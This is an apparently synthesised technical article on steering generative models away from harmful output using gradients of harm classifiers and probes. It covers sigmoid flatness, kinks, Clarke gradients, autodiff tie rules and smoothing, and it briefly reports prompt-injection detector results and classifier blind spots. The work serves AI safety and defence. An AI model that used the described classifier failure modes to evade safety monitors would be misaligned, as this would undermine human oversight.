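# Gradient-based safety steering near sharp decision boundaries in learned harm classifiers

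## Harm scores and how their gradients steer a model

Gradient-based safety steering is a family of methods for turning a generative AI model away from harmful output while it runs, without changing its parameters. A separate and usually much smaller model, the harm classifier, scores the harmfulness of what the generator is producing. The method then calculates which small change to the generator's state or output would lower that score fastest, and makes the change. Researchers have tried this on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and on diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from a random starting point step by step.

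A safety filter can use the same classifier, but it can only pass or block an answer, whereas steering can guide the model to an acceptable one. The classifier assigns a harm score, with higher scores meaning more harmful. A filter works if this score falls on the correct side of a threshold. Steering also requires the score's gradient to be correct, but ordinary training fits the score to labels without checking its gradient.

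### From labelled examples to a verdict

Training starts with examples that people, or another classifier, have labelled harmful (y = 1) or safe (y = 0). An example may be a text, an image or a hidden state, which is the vector of numbers inside a language model at one layer and one token. Researchers call a classifier trained on hidden states a probe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains one by passing each prompt through the language model Llama-3.1-8B, taking the 4,096 numbers in the final hidden state at the last token, and fitting a small neural network to predict the label from them. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's internal states contain, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Probes have since become safety monitors that need little extra computation, because they reuse features that the language model has already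 computed.

The classifier's raw output is a logit z, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps z to a value p between 0 and 1. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an example labelled harmful and −log(1 − p) for one labelled safe. A confident mistake therefore produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. An optimiser adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the total loss.

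Guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge text, compute the same kind of score differently. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)), which equals the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. The system classifies the content as unsafe if p ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score equals the threshold. For a single logit z and τ = 0.5, the boundary is where z = 0.

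A filter's results depend heavily on its threshold. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in material the model will read. At τ = 0.5, a standard probe sent a median of 31.5% of tool outputs (texts that external programs return to the model) to a second check. A stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal outputs, cleared most of the harmless look-alikes and still caught most successful attacks. The threshold matters less for steering, because moving it shifts the decision boundary and can change when steering switches on, but leaves the gradient of the score unchanged at every point.

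In current guard models, p is not a very reliable estimate of the probability of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, across seven benchmarks: 9.5 percentage points for Llama-Guard 3 8B and 25.8 for Granite Guardian 3.0 2B. Coarse labels add to the problem. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained hidden-state classifiers on whole responses, so every token of a harmful response was labeled harmful, including the tokens of an innocuous opening sentence. Because one opening can lead to a safe or an unsafe answer, *ProbGuard* (2026) samples many continuations and trains on the estimated chance that the answer will turn out unsafe.

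### The gradient update

The gradient of a score s at a point x, written ∇s(x), is the vector of the score's rates of change along each coordinate. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the basic steering update moves the other way:

x' = x − η∇s(x)

Here η is the step size. Steering uses the gradient to change the example while keeping the classifier's weights fixed, whereas training does the reverse. For a small step, the score falls by roughly η‖∇s(x)‖². This estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between x and x', and most problems with the gradient arise when that assumption fails.

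*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) applied this update to hidden states with almost no changes, but to steer conversational tone and debating style rather than harm. Adding small steps improved the steering smoothly, while several large steps could degrade the text. Systems that use a safety score, where higher means safer, add the gradient instead of subtracting it.

### Hidden states, tokens and noisy images

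A hidden state is the easiest thing to steer because it is already a vector of real numbers. Tran and colleagues run their classifier on the hidden state at layer 20 of the language model at every token, and shift the state whenever the classifier indicates that it is on the unsafe side of the boundary or heading there. They treat the classifier as a control barrier function, which is non-negative on the safe set, and constrain its rate of change so that the hidden state stays in that set.

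Text is harder to steer because tokens are discrete, so the harm score has no gradient with respect to them and a method needs a continuous substitute. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) used the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that a language model first looks up for each token. Their harm score came from OpenAI's moderation service, which returns scores but no gradients, so they estimated the gradient from the scores. They added random noise to the embeddings, generated a response, scored it, and weighted each noise vector by the change in score that it produced. Eight noise vectors per step were enough on the models tested. After steering, every embedding was still closest to its original token, so the prompt's text was unchanged even though the model responded to it differently.

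Ordinary image classifiers are hard to use with diffusion models because they have only seen clean pictures, and a diffusion model's picture is mostly noise for much of the process. One remedy is to train the classifier on noisy data. Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, trained a classifier on 6,000 images in the compressed, partly noisy form that the diffusion model uses, and added its gradient to the denoising steps. This is a form of classifier guidance, in which the gradient pushes samples into a chosen class. The other remedy is to predict the finished picture from the noisy one and classify the prediction. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, replace the predicted picture x₀ with x₀ − γ∇log p_h(x₀), where p_h is the harm score and γ the step size. They do this only when p_h reaches a threshold, because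 they consider low scores unreliable. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also score the predicted picture, but use the gradient to change the embedding of the text prompt instead of the picture.

### An early case: Plug and Play Language Models

Gradient-based steering of language models goes back at least to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), in which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues used single-layer classifiers to steer GPT-2, a 345-million-parameter model that is tiny by present standards. Before each new token, their method changed the stored keys and values, the internal vectors the model uses to refer back to earlier text. It made three to ten such changes per token, each following the gradient of log p(a|x), the log-probability that the text x has the desired attribute a.

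The classifier had to score a word that the model had not yet chosen. Choosing one would have prevented gradients from being computed through that step, so the method fed forward an average of all the word embeddings, weighted by the model's next-word probabilities. The team also divided each gradient by a power of its length. In the toxicity experiments that power was one, so the step size did not depend on how steep the score was.

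Those experiments are still instructive because four volunteers, rather than a classifier, labelled the results. On prompts that an attack had optimised to provoke racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, it fell from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%, but rose from 8% to 10%. Dathathri and colleagues also warned that the update, "left unchecked", drives the model towards improbable text that gets the desired classifier score but makes no sense. They called such texts fooling examples, and countered them by keeping the steered word probabilities close to those of the unsteered model.

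### Four shapes that cause trouble

A kink is a point where the score is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, so it has no single gradient there. The most common source is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a component that outputs max(0, z) and bends at zero. Oozeer and colleagues built their classifier from ReLUs, while Tran and colleagues used a smooth alternative, the GELU. Saglam and Kalogerias take the highest of 13 category scores, which also creates a kink wherever two categories tie for first place, though in their runs the leading category for each prompt stayed the same during optimisation. Where the gradient doesn't exist, mathematicians can use the Clarke generalised gradient, the set of all averages of the gradients found arbitrarily near the point.

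At a jump, the score itself changes abruptly. The standard case is a hard verdict, which is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. *OpenGuardrails* describes the derivative of such a label as undefined, which is strictly true only at the threshold. Elsewhere the derivative is zero, which also gives no direction for steering.

Most neural classifiers are continuous functions because they are built from continuous operations: matrix multiplications, ReLUs or GELUs, and a sigmoid. Operations such as thresholding, rounding or picking a single word introduce jumps. People who call a harm score "discontinuous at the boundary" therefore usually mean that the verdict jumps there, or are loosely describing a region where the score is steep.

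In a steep region, the score is differentiable but changes greatly over a short distance. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the score and the distance moved. Saglam and Kalogerias inferred a steep region near the safety boundary from the behaviour of Llama 3.1. The method only had to bring the moderation score below 0.01, but it reached an average of 0.001 in fewer than two steps. The inference is reasonable, but it concerns the language model and the moderation score together. A small change to the prompt may have switched the model from complying to refusing, in which case the overshoot would be weak evidence about the classifier on its own.

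In a flat region, by contrast, the score hardly changes and the gradient is close to zero, often because the classifier's confidence is very high.

### One sigmoid, two problems

A simple function can have both steep and flat regions. Take a state with one coordinate x, harmful when x is positive, and let p = σ(50x). The slope of p is 50p(1 − p), which is 12.5 at the boundary. At x = 0.2, p is 0.99995 and the slope is only about 0.002. The function is differentiable everywhere, but no fixed step size η works well both at the boundary and far from it. With η = 0.01, a state starting at 0.2 needs close to 900 steps to reach the boundary. With η = 10, that state's first step is a useful size, about 0.02, but a state on the boundary would move a distance of 125.

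Descending −log(1 − p), the training loss for an example labelled safe, removes the flatness. Its slope is 50p, which is 25 at the boundary and almost 50 at x = 0.2. With η = 0.001, the same state crosses the boundary in five steps. The slope of log p is instead 50(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

| x | p | Slope of p | Slope of log p | Slope of −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
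| −0.2 (safe) | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.002 |
| 0 (boundary) | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 46 |
| 0.2 (harmful) | 0.99995 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 50 |

Descending log p gives almost no push where the score is worst and a strong push to states that are already safe. Kil and colleagues both raise the log-probability of the safe class and lower that of the harmful one, but when their classifier is nearly certain of harm, only the safe-class term still has much of a gradient. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues descend log p_h, but their p_h is a similarity between an image and a phrase and involves no sigmoid, so this flatness does not arise. Oozeer and colleagues avoid it by using raw logits, whose slope in the example is 50 everywhere.

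For a classifier with one logit, the choice of loss affects how far the state moves but not the direction. By the chain rule, the gradient of −log(1 − p) is p∇z, and the gradients of p and log p are also positive multiples of ∇z. If the logit is flat, all of these losses are flat too. In single-precision arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 17, and log(1 − p) then has no finite value, so a program should compute the loss directly from the logit as log(1 + e^z).

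An error in a gradient's length can matter even when its direction is right. Na and colleagues showed this with a two-dimensional toy problem in which safety falls with distance r from a safest point. They compared the scores exp(−r²/2) and exp(−r⁴/2), which rank every pair of points the same way and so can classify every point the same way. The gradients of their logarithms have lengths r and 2r³. At r = 2, the distance from the safest point to the centre of the unguided samples, the second gradient is eight times as long as the first. A diffusion model balances this gradient against its own tendency to produce likely images, and in the toy problem the second score moved the samples further from the correct distribution. Moving the text embedding instead of the samples made the result less sensitive to the shape of the score.

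### Whether the score falls, and whether harm falls with it

Slopes and step sizes affect whether following the gradient lowers the harm score, but not whether a lower score means less harm. Even a perfectly smooth score can fail to track harm. Tran and colleagues say their mathematical guarantee holds only if the learned function captures the safety property that people care about.

Saglam and Kalogerias's results are strong evidence on the first point. On 2,000 adversarial prompts, the number of Llama 3.1 responses that the moderation service flagged fell from 218 to zero. But the same service supplied the score the method minimised, the stopping rule and the final count, so the count would not reveal errors in how the service scores harm. The service also gives a high score to a refusal that repeats the harmful request, so part of any improvement could come from differently worded refusals.

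Classifiers built for the same task can produce very different results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared two prompt-injection detectors fine-tuned from the same base network. ProtectAI Guard v2 raised false alarms on 4.2% of harmless inputs but caught none of the harmful requests and only 8% of the indirect injections. Deepset v2 caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. Gradient descent on either score would be easy, but there is little reason to expect the two descents to end in the same place.

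Kil and colleagues encountered this problem with images. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, rates a picture as safe when excessive guidance has reduced it to noise, because the detector finds no body. They therefore used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to sort the outputs into safe, partial nudity, full nudity and irrelevant. On one benchmark of adversarial prompts, their method cut full nudity from 43.0% of images to 9.9% by this measure, while the share that NudeNet flagged rose from 64.1% to 69.7%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from partial nudity, which Kil and colleagues count as a success and which rose from 33.8% to 47.9%.

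## What a gradient means where the harm score has a kink

The steering update x' = x − η∇s(x) needs the gradient of the harm score s at the current state x, but s has no gradient at a kink. Software returns a vector there anyway. Whether a step against that vector lowers the score depends on the shape of the kink and on how the programmer coded the score.

### Where kinks come from

Take a small harm classifier with one hidden layer of ReLUs, whose logit is

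z(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Unit j switches on or off at the hyperplane wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0 in the space of hidden states. Between these hyperplanes, the logit is linear and its gradient is constant. Crossing hyperplane j adds aⱼwⱼ to the gradient if the unit switches on and subtracts it if the unit switches off. In a wide classifier this is usually a small part of the total gradient, so each kink is mild, but a long step can cross many.

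Taking the maximum of several category scores, as Saglam and Kalogerias do, produces fewer but sharper kinks. Where two categories tie for the highest score, the whole gradient switches from one category's to the other's, and the two may point in very different directions. Mathematically, this is still a ReLU kink. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that ReLUs can express absolute values, maxima and minima: |t| = ReLU(2t) − t, and 2 max(a, b) = a + b + |a − b|.

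Descending the harm score moves a state away from a kink shaped like the tip of −|y| and towards one shaped like the bottom of |y|, whichever side the state starts on. The maximum of several smooth scores only has kinks that bend like |y|, so descent can hold a state at a point where the highest scores are tied.

### Why "almost everywhere" does not settle the matter

By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, so the points without a gradient have zero volume. Classifiers built from matrix multiplications, ReLUs and sigmoids are Lipschitz, so a state drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, gives this as the "pragmatic" reason not to worry about ReLUs during training, since from a random start there is practically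 no chance that a ReLU's input is exactly zero.

Steering can move states toward a kink, so they may end up near one more often than randomly chosen states would. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for violence and 0.7 for self-harm, and the method lowers the higher of the two scores. The violence score falls until the two are equal, unless the same steps also reduce the self-harm score. The state then stays near the tie, because any step that lowers only one score leaves the other as the maximum. The highest-scoring category never changed in Saglam and Kalogerias's runs, so their results do not test this situation.

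Computers also store numbers with finite precision, which can turn near-ties into exact ties. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has only 128 values from 0.5 up to 1, so two category scores in that range can easily round to the same number.

Optimisation can create such ties even at higher precision. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tuned language models so that a small evaluation would predict their worst failures in deployment. Unlike steering on a harm score, this training minimises the forecast's error and changes the model's weights rather than its hidden states. But the forecast comes from a line fitted to the highest risk scores, and selecting those scores creates kinks at ties, as taking a maximum does. Before training, there were almost no ties at the relevant ranks. After they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to protect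 a password, 44 of 70 held-out cases had exact duplicates among the top ten scores in 32-bit arithmetic.

When Schwarzer and Niekum tested ties directly, the gradients stayed finite. But they found that if rounding left a tiny non-zero variance among tied scores, the gradient could reach about 10³⁵, so a finite gradient may still be unusable.

### The Clarke generalised gradient and its shortest element

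To construct the Clarke generalised gradient at a point x, take every sequence of points that approaches x and at which the score s is differentiable. Collect the limits of their gradients, then add all weighted averages of those limits:

∂s(x) = conv { lim ∇s(xₖ) : xₖ → x, s differentiable at each xₖ }

Here "conv" means the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the given vectors. Where s is smooth, ∂s(x) contains only the ordinary gradient. For a ReLU at zero, it is the interval from 0 to 1. For a maximum of smooth scores, it contains every weighted average of the gradients of the scores tied for highest.

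Besides helping to choose a direction, this set shows how steep the score is near the point, as measured by the length of its longest vector. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) uses the set to compute guaranteed bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant. The method does not scale to large networks, and computing the constant exactly for ReLU networks is NP-hard. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for functions with several outputs to analyse controllers with control barrier functions. The safety correction in these controllers has a kink where it switches on.

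For steering, the most useful member of the set is its shortest vector, g*. Every other member g satisfies g·g* ≥ ‖g*‖², because otherwise moving slightly from g* towards g would give a shorter vector that is still in the set. If g* is not zero, a small step of −ηg* therefore lowers the score by at least roughly η‖g*‖². This matches a gradient step on a smooth score, which lowers it by roughly η times the gradient's squared length, and no other member of the set guarantees a decrease of η times its own squared length.

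If g* is zero, the point is called Clarke critical, and the set gives no descent direction. Every local minimum and every local maximum is critical. For −|y| at y = 0, the set runs from −1 to 1 and so contains zero, even though moving either way lowers the function. A program that stops whenever g* is zero could therefore stop at a local maximum.

### A two-dimensional example

Let the harm score be

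h(x, y) = x + 3|y|

which is also the maximum of two linear scores, x + 3y and x − 3y. Its gradient is (1, 3) where y is positive and (1, −3) where y is negative. At y = 0 the Clarke set contains every vector (1, t) with t between −3 and 3, and the shortest is (1, 0).

Suppose the harm score is h(x, y) = x + 3|y|, which has a kink at y = 0. The one-sided gradients there are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the limits of the true gradients from above and below. From a point on the kink, a step against (1, 3) with step size η lowers x by η but moves y to −3η, which adds 9η to the score, so h rises by 8η. A step against (1, −3) raises h by the same amount. A step of η along (−1, 0), however, lowers h by η.

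Real states usually land beside a kink, where the gradient exists and a small enough gradient descent step lowers the score. Problems arise when a step crosses the kink. The table compares ordinary gradient descent with steps along (−1, 0), both starting at (0, 0.1) with η = 0.1.

| Step | State under gradient descent | h | State moving along (−1, 0) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.1) | 0.3 | (0, 0.1) | 0.3 |
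| 1 | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (−0.3, −0.2) | 0.3 | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.0 |
| 4 | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.1 | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.1 |

Gradient descent zigzags across the kink, so the result in this example depends on when the method stops. With a threshold of 0.2, the zigzagging state enters the safe set at step 2 and leaves it at step 3. A method that makes a fixed number of updates per token could stop at either step. The zigzag does not slow average progress here, since both paths have the same score at every even step.

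A smaller step shrinks the zigzag in proportion, but also slows progress. Choosing the step length that lowers h most each time gives a worse result here. From (0, 0.1), the best step against the gradient has η = 1/30 and ends at (−1/30, 0), on the kink. If the program then uses (1, 3) or (1, −3) as its gradient, no step length lowers h further, so the method stalls even though h has no minimum.

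For two tied scores with gradients a and b, the shortest vector is λa + (1 − λ)b, where λ = b·(b − a)/‖a − b‖², limited to the range 0 to 1. In the example λ is 0.5. For more scores, finding the weights is a small quadratic optimisation problem, and most of the computation goes into finding a separate gradient for each score. Scores rarely tie exactly, so a practical method also has to treat near-ties as ties. The right-hand path in the table does this. At y = 0.1 the two linear scores differ by 0.6, and a tolerance of that size would select (−1, 0) at every step.

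Shortest-element descent is realistic for a handful of category scores, but much less so for the kinks inside a ReLU classifier. If m of the network's units have an input of exactly zero, up to 2ᵐ combinations of "on" and "off" may occur nearby, each with its own gradient, so the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as m grows.

### What automatic differentiation returns

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute gradients by automatic differentiation. They break a program into elementary operations, look up a stored derivative for each, and combine these using the chain rule. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, but according to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020), both libraries return 0 there instead of an error.

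For a single ReLU, 0 is a valid slope at the kink because it belongs to the Clarke set. But combining several ReLUs can give a wrong slope. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (Kakade and Lee, 2018) gives the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This function equals x, so it has no kink and its slope is 1 everywhere, yet both libraries report a slope of 0 at x = 0. The formula 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) also equals x, and its reported slope at x = 0 is 10.

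Assigning ReLU a different derivative at zero would not solve the problem, because the computed gradient depends on how the program is written as well as on the function it computes. A derivative of 1/2 makes both formulas give the right gradient. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and its gradient at zero is right only if the derivative s satisfies s² + s = 1, which gives about 0.618.

Scores with real kinks have the same problem. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) considers 2ReLU(x) − ⅓ReLU(−x), which has slope ⅓ to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right. Its Clarke set at zero runs from ⅓ to 2, but automatic differentiation returns 0 there. A steering method that reached this point would stop, even though moving left lowers the score.

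Kakade and Lee give a better algorithm, which picks a random direction and, at each kink, uses the piece of the function that lies in that direction. Under a condition on how the elementary operations are programmed, it returns a member of the Clarke set using at most about six times as much computation as evaluating the function. Membership in the Clarke set is still not enough for steering. For h at y = 0, the algorithm would return (1, 3) or (1, −3), and a step against either raises the score.

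Computing a gradient through a maximum requires a rule for ties. Boustany studied max-pooling, an operation in image classifiers that keeps the largest value in each small patch, and reports that standard libraries pass the whole gradient to the first tied entry. The alternative is to divide the gradient equally among the tied entries, which gives the shortest vector in the Clarke set of the maximum as a function of its entries. If h is written as the maximum of its two linear scores, passing the whole gradient to the first score gives (1, 3) at a tie, and dividing it equally gives (1, 0).

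That success depends on the example being symmetric. If the tied scores have gradients (1, 5) and (1, −1), the equal average is (1, 2). A step of size η against it lowers the first score by 11η but raises the second by η, so the maximum rises. The shortest vector is again (1, 0), which weights the two gradients 1 to 5.

### What conservative fields guarantee

If automatic differentiation can be wrong at kinks, its success in training needs an explanation. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, provide one through a weaker idea of a derivative. A conservative field D assigns a set of vectors to every point, subject to some technical conditions. Its defining property concerns paths. For any reasonably well-behaved path γ(t) from one point to another, with t running from 0 to 1,

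s(γ(1)) − s(γ(0)) = ∫ v(t)·γ'(t) dt

whichever vectors v(t) one picks from D(γ(t)). In other words, adding up the reported slopes along a path gives the correct total change in the score, even if some individual slopes are wrong.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that the outputs of automatic differentiation form such a field for a class of functions that includes nearly all deep networks in use. They also prove that the output equals the true gradient except on finitely many smooth surfaces of lower dimension.

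This second result is not obvious, because one layer can map a whole region of inputs onto a kink in the next. In ReLU(ReLU(x)), every negative x gives the outer ReLU an input of exactly zero, where it has no derivative, so the ordinary chain rule doesn't apply. The program still returns the right slope because it multiplies the arbitrary derivative it assigns to the outer ReLU at zero by the inner ReLU's derivative, which is zero.

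If the step sizes shrink suitably and the weights stay bounded during training, every limit point of stochastic gradient descent is a critical point of the field. Some critical points are artefacts of the program, like the false zero slope of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) also shows that training from a random start avoids these artefacts with probability one.

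Steering can rely on the path property and on gradients being correct away from kinks. The convergence theorems are much less relevant because they describe the limit of many shrinking steps, whereas steering typically takes a few fixed-size steps from a state the prompt determines. They do not rule out the zigzag in the table, where every reported gradient was correct.

### How often the convention matters in practice

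These theorems assume exact arithmetic, and Bertoin and colleagues tested what happens without it. They trained two copies of a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the same initial weights and data, setting the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. In theory the copies should never differ. In 32-bit arithmetic they stayed identical until the 65th training step, when the input to one ReLU was exactly zero, and then diverged. In 64-bit arithmetic they did not diverge.

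The team then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small network and checked whether the two conventions ever gave different gradients on the digit dataset.

| Arithmetic | Sets of weights with any difference | Batches affected | Median size of the difference, relative to the default gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% | 117 |
| 32-bit | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 |
| 64-bit | 0% | 0% | 0 |

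The effect looks common in the first column because each set of weights was tested on the whole dataset. For a single batch of images, the coincidence was rare but changed the gradient greatly. Larger networks had more of these coincidences. In training, setting the derivative at zero above about 0.1 reduced the accuracy of one standard image classifier, and the usual choice of 0 worked best.

Boustany found that ties are more common in max-pooling, partly because images contain patches of identical pixels, such as a plain background. In 16-bit arithmetic, the choice of tie-breaking rule changed the gradient for all the weights sampled. Networks trained about equally well under any of the rules that returned short vectors, but training could become unstable under rules that returned long ones.

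Both experiments concern gradients with respect to a network's weights, whereas steering uses gradients with respect to a hidden state or an image. These pass through the same ReLUs and maxima, so the same errors can occur, but neither experiment shows how often they would change a steered output. With the default convention and a small classifier, I expect exact zeros to cause far less trouble than large steps across a tie between categories.

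### Replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp

A designer can also remove the kink from the score. The standard smooth substitute for the maximum of K scores s₁, …, s_K is log-sum-exp:

M(x) = (1/κ) ln Σᵢ exp(κsᵢ(x))

A larger κ makes M follow the maximum more closely. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times that term, so M lies between the true maximum and the maximum plus ln(K)/κ. With 14 scores and κ = 100, the error is at most 0.026. The error is largest when all the scores tie, and M always overstates harm. For a minimum of several safety margins, −(1/κ) ln Σᵢ exp(−κsᵢ) understates the margin by at most the same amount, so both approximations err toward caution.

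The gradient of M is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with weights proportional to exp(κsᵢ). Scores far below the highest have almost no influence, while scores nearly tied for the highest split most of the weight. Smoothing adds no steepness, because an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. However, the curvature, or the rate at which the gradient changes, grows with κ.

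For the example h = x + 3|y|, the smoothed score is x + (1/κ) ln(2 cosh(3κy)). Its slope in the y direction is 3 tanh(3κy), which goes from almost −3 to almost 3 over a narrow band around zero. Smoothing therefore replaces the kink with a very sharp turn, whose curvature at y = 0 is 9κ, or 900 for κ = 100.

Smoothing doesn't help when a step jumps over the turn. At y = 0.1 and κ = 100, the slope differs from 3 by far less than rounding error, so descent with η = 0.1 zigzags exactly as before. To settle at the bottom, gradient descent needs η below 2/(9κ), which is about 0.002 at κ = 100. Keeping η at 0.1 requires κ below about 2.2, and the smoothing error can then reach 0.31, roughly the size of the smaller overshoot in the zigzag.

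If the steps are small enough for the chosen κ, log-sum-exp finds the right direction without a list of tied scores or a tolerance for near-ties. In the asymmetric case with gradients (1, 5) and (1, −1), its gradient at the exact tie is their equal average, (1, 2). But the smoothed valley floor lies slightly to one side, at y ≈ −0.0027 for κ = 100. There the weights are 1 to 5, and the gradient is the shortest vector, (1, 0).

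With κ = 100 and a score near 1, exp(κsᵢ) is about 10⁴³, too large for a 32-bit number, so a program should subtract the highest score before exponentiating and add it back afterwards. The same smoothing turns a single ReLU into softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ), which is the log-sum-exp of 0 and t with κ = 1. Replacing a classifier's ReLUs after training changes its scores, so designers normally choose a smooth unit before training, as Tran and colleagues did with the GELU. Averaging the score over small random perturbations of the state also rounds off kinks.

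## Why gradients fail at jumps and on flat regions, and what smoothing restores

If a state has one coordinate and the boundary is at zero, a hard verdict is the unit step function, with f(x) = 1 for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 0 for x < 0. Its slope is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it does not exist because (f(0) − f(−h))/h = 1/h grows without limit as h shrinks. A gradient step therefore does not move a harmful state, whatever the step size and however close the state is to the boundary.

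Most designers would steer on a classifier's score rather than its verdict if they had both, but token selection also creates jumps. A language model that always picks the most probable next token gives the same answer across a region of nearby prompt embeddings. Any score of that answer, even one from a smooth classifier, is therefore constant within the region and can jump at its edge.

The Clarke generalised gradient handles kinks but not jumps, because its theory assumes a Lipschitz function. Two points on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close while their verdicts differ by 1, so the ratio of the change in verdict to distance has no upper limit. Applying the definition anyway is misleading, because all the gradients near the jump are zero and the set at x = 0 therefore contains only zero, as it would at a smooth minimum. The path property of conservative fields also fails, because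 adding up the slopes from x = −1 to x = 1 gives 0, but the verdict changes by 1.

### Averaging the score over noise

Smoothing replaces f(x) with its average over random perturbations of the state:

F(x) = E[f(x + w)]

Here w is a Gaussian noise vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. From here on, σ is this noise width, not the sigmoid. If f is a verdict, F(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of the state counts as harmful.

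To find the gradient of F, write the average as an integral over the point u = x + w where the noisy copy lands, with q as the Gaussian density:

F(x) = ∫ f(u) q(u − x) du

Now x appears only inside q, so f never has to be differentiated. The gradient of q(u − x) with respect to x is q(u − x)(u − x)/σ², and putting w back in place of u − x gives

∇F(x) = E[f(x + w) w]/σ²

A program can estimate this by drawing noise vectors, evaluating f at each noisy copy, and averaging the vectors weighted by those values. The estimate needs only values of f, so f may have jumps or run on an outside service. *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* (Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from 1977, in which Gupal and Norkin smoothed discontinuous functions with uniform noise.

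If f is differentiable, the gradient of F approaches the gradient of f as the noise narrows. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses this result in reinforcement learning. At a jump, f has no gradient, and as the noise narrows, the slope of F grows without limit at the boundary and shrinks to zero away from it.

### The noise has to reach the boundary

For the unit step, the slope of F is φ(x/σ)/σ, where φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. The table shows this slope at three distances from the boundary. The last column gives the smoothed score in the middle of a strip 0.2 wide, for a different verdict that is 1 only inside that strip.

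| Noise width σ | Slope at the boundary | Slope at distance 0.2 | Slope at distance 1 | Smoothed score inside the narrow harmful strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.99 | 0.54 | about 10⁻²¹ | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

With σ = 0.1, a state at distance 1 is still on a nearly flat region, because almost no noisy copies cross the boundary. The slope at distance x is φ(x/σ)/σ, and setting its derivative with respect to σ to zero shows that it is greatest when σ = x. The noise should therefore be about as wide as the distance to the boundary.

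That much noise blurs the boundary. The smoothed step climbs from 0.16 to 0.84 between −σ and σ, and details narrower than σ largely disappear. With σ = 0.5, the middle of the harmful strip scores only 0.16, so a system thresholding F at 0.5 would classify it as safe. A safer design uses F to choose the direction and the original f to decide when to stop.

The noise also moves a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates about 64σ in total (√4096 = 64), but only about σ towards or away from a flat boundary. Noise wide enough to reach the boundary may therefore take the state far outside the range of states the classifier was trained on.

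One compromise is to start with wide noise and narrow it gradually. Andrieu and colleagues proved that this procedure converges even when f has bounded jumps, which the standard analysis of Gaussian smoothing, by Nesterov and Spokoiny, does not allow. If f has jumps but no measurement noise, the theorem guarantees that the gradient of the smoothed score tends to zero only if the step size shrinks faster than the cube of σ. This guarantee is weak reassurance for safety steering, because the smoothed gradient also tends to zero as the noise narrows when a state is stuck on a flat, harmful region.

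### Averaged gradients miss the jump

A designer who can differentiate f might instead average its gradients at the noisy copies. For a smooth score, this also estimates the gradient of the smoothed score, often with less variance. For the unit step, it gives zero because the step is flat at every copy, but the smoothed step has slope φ(x/σ)/σ.

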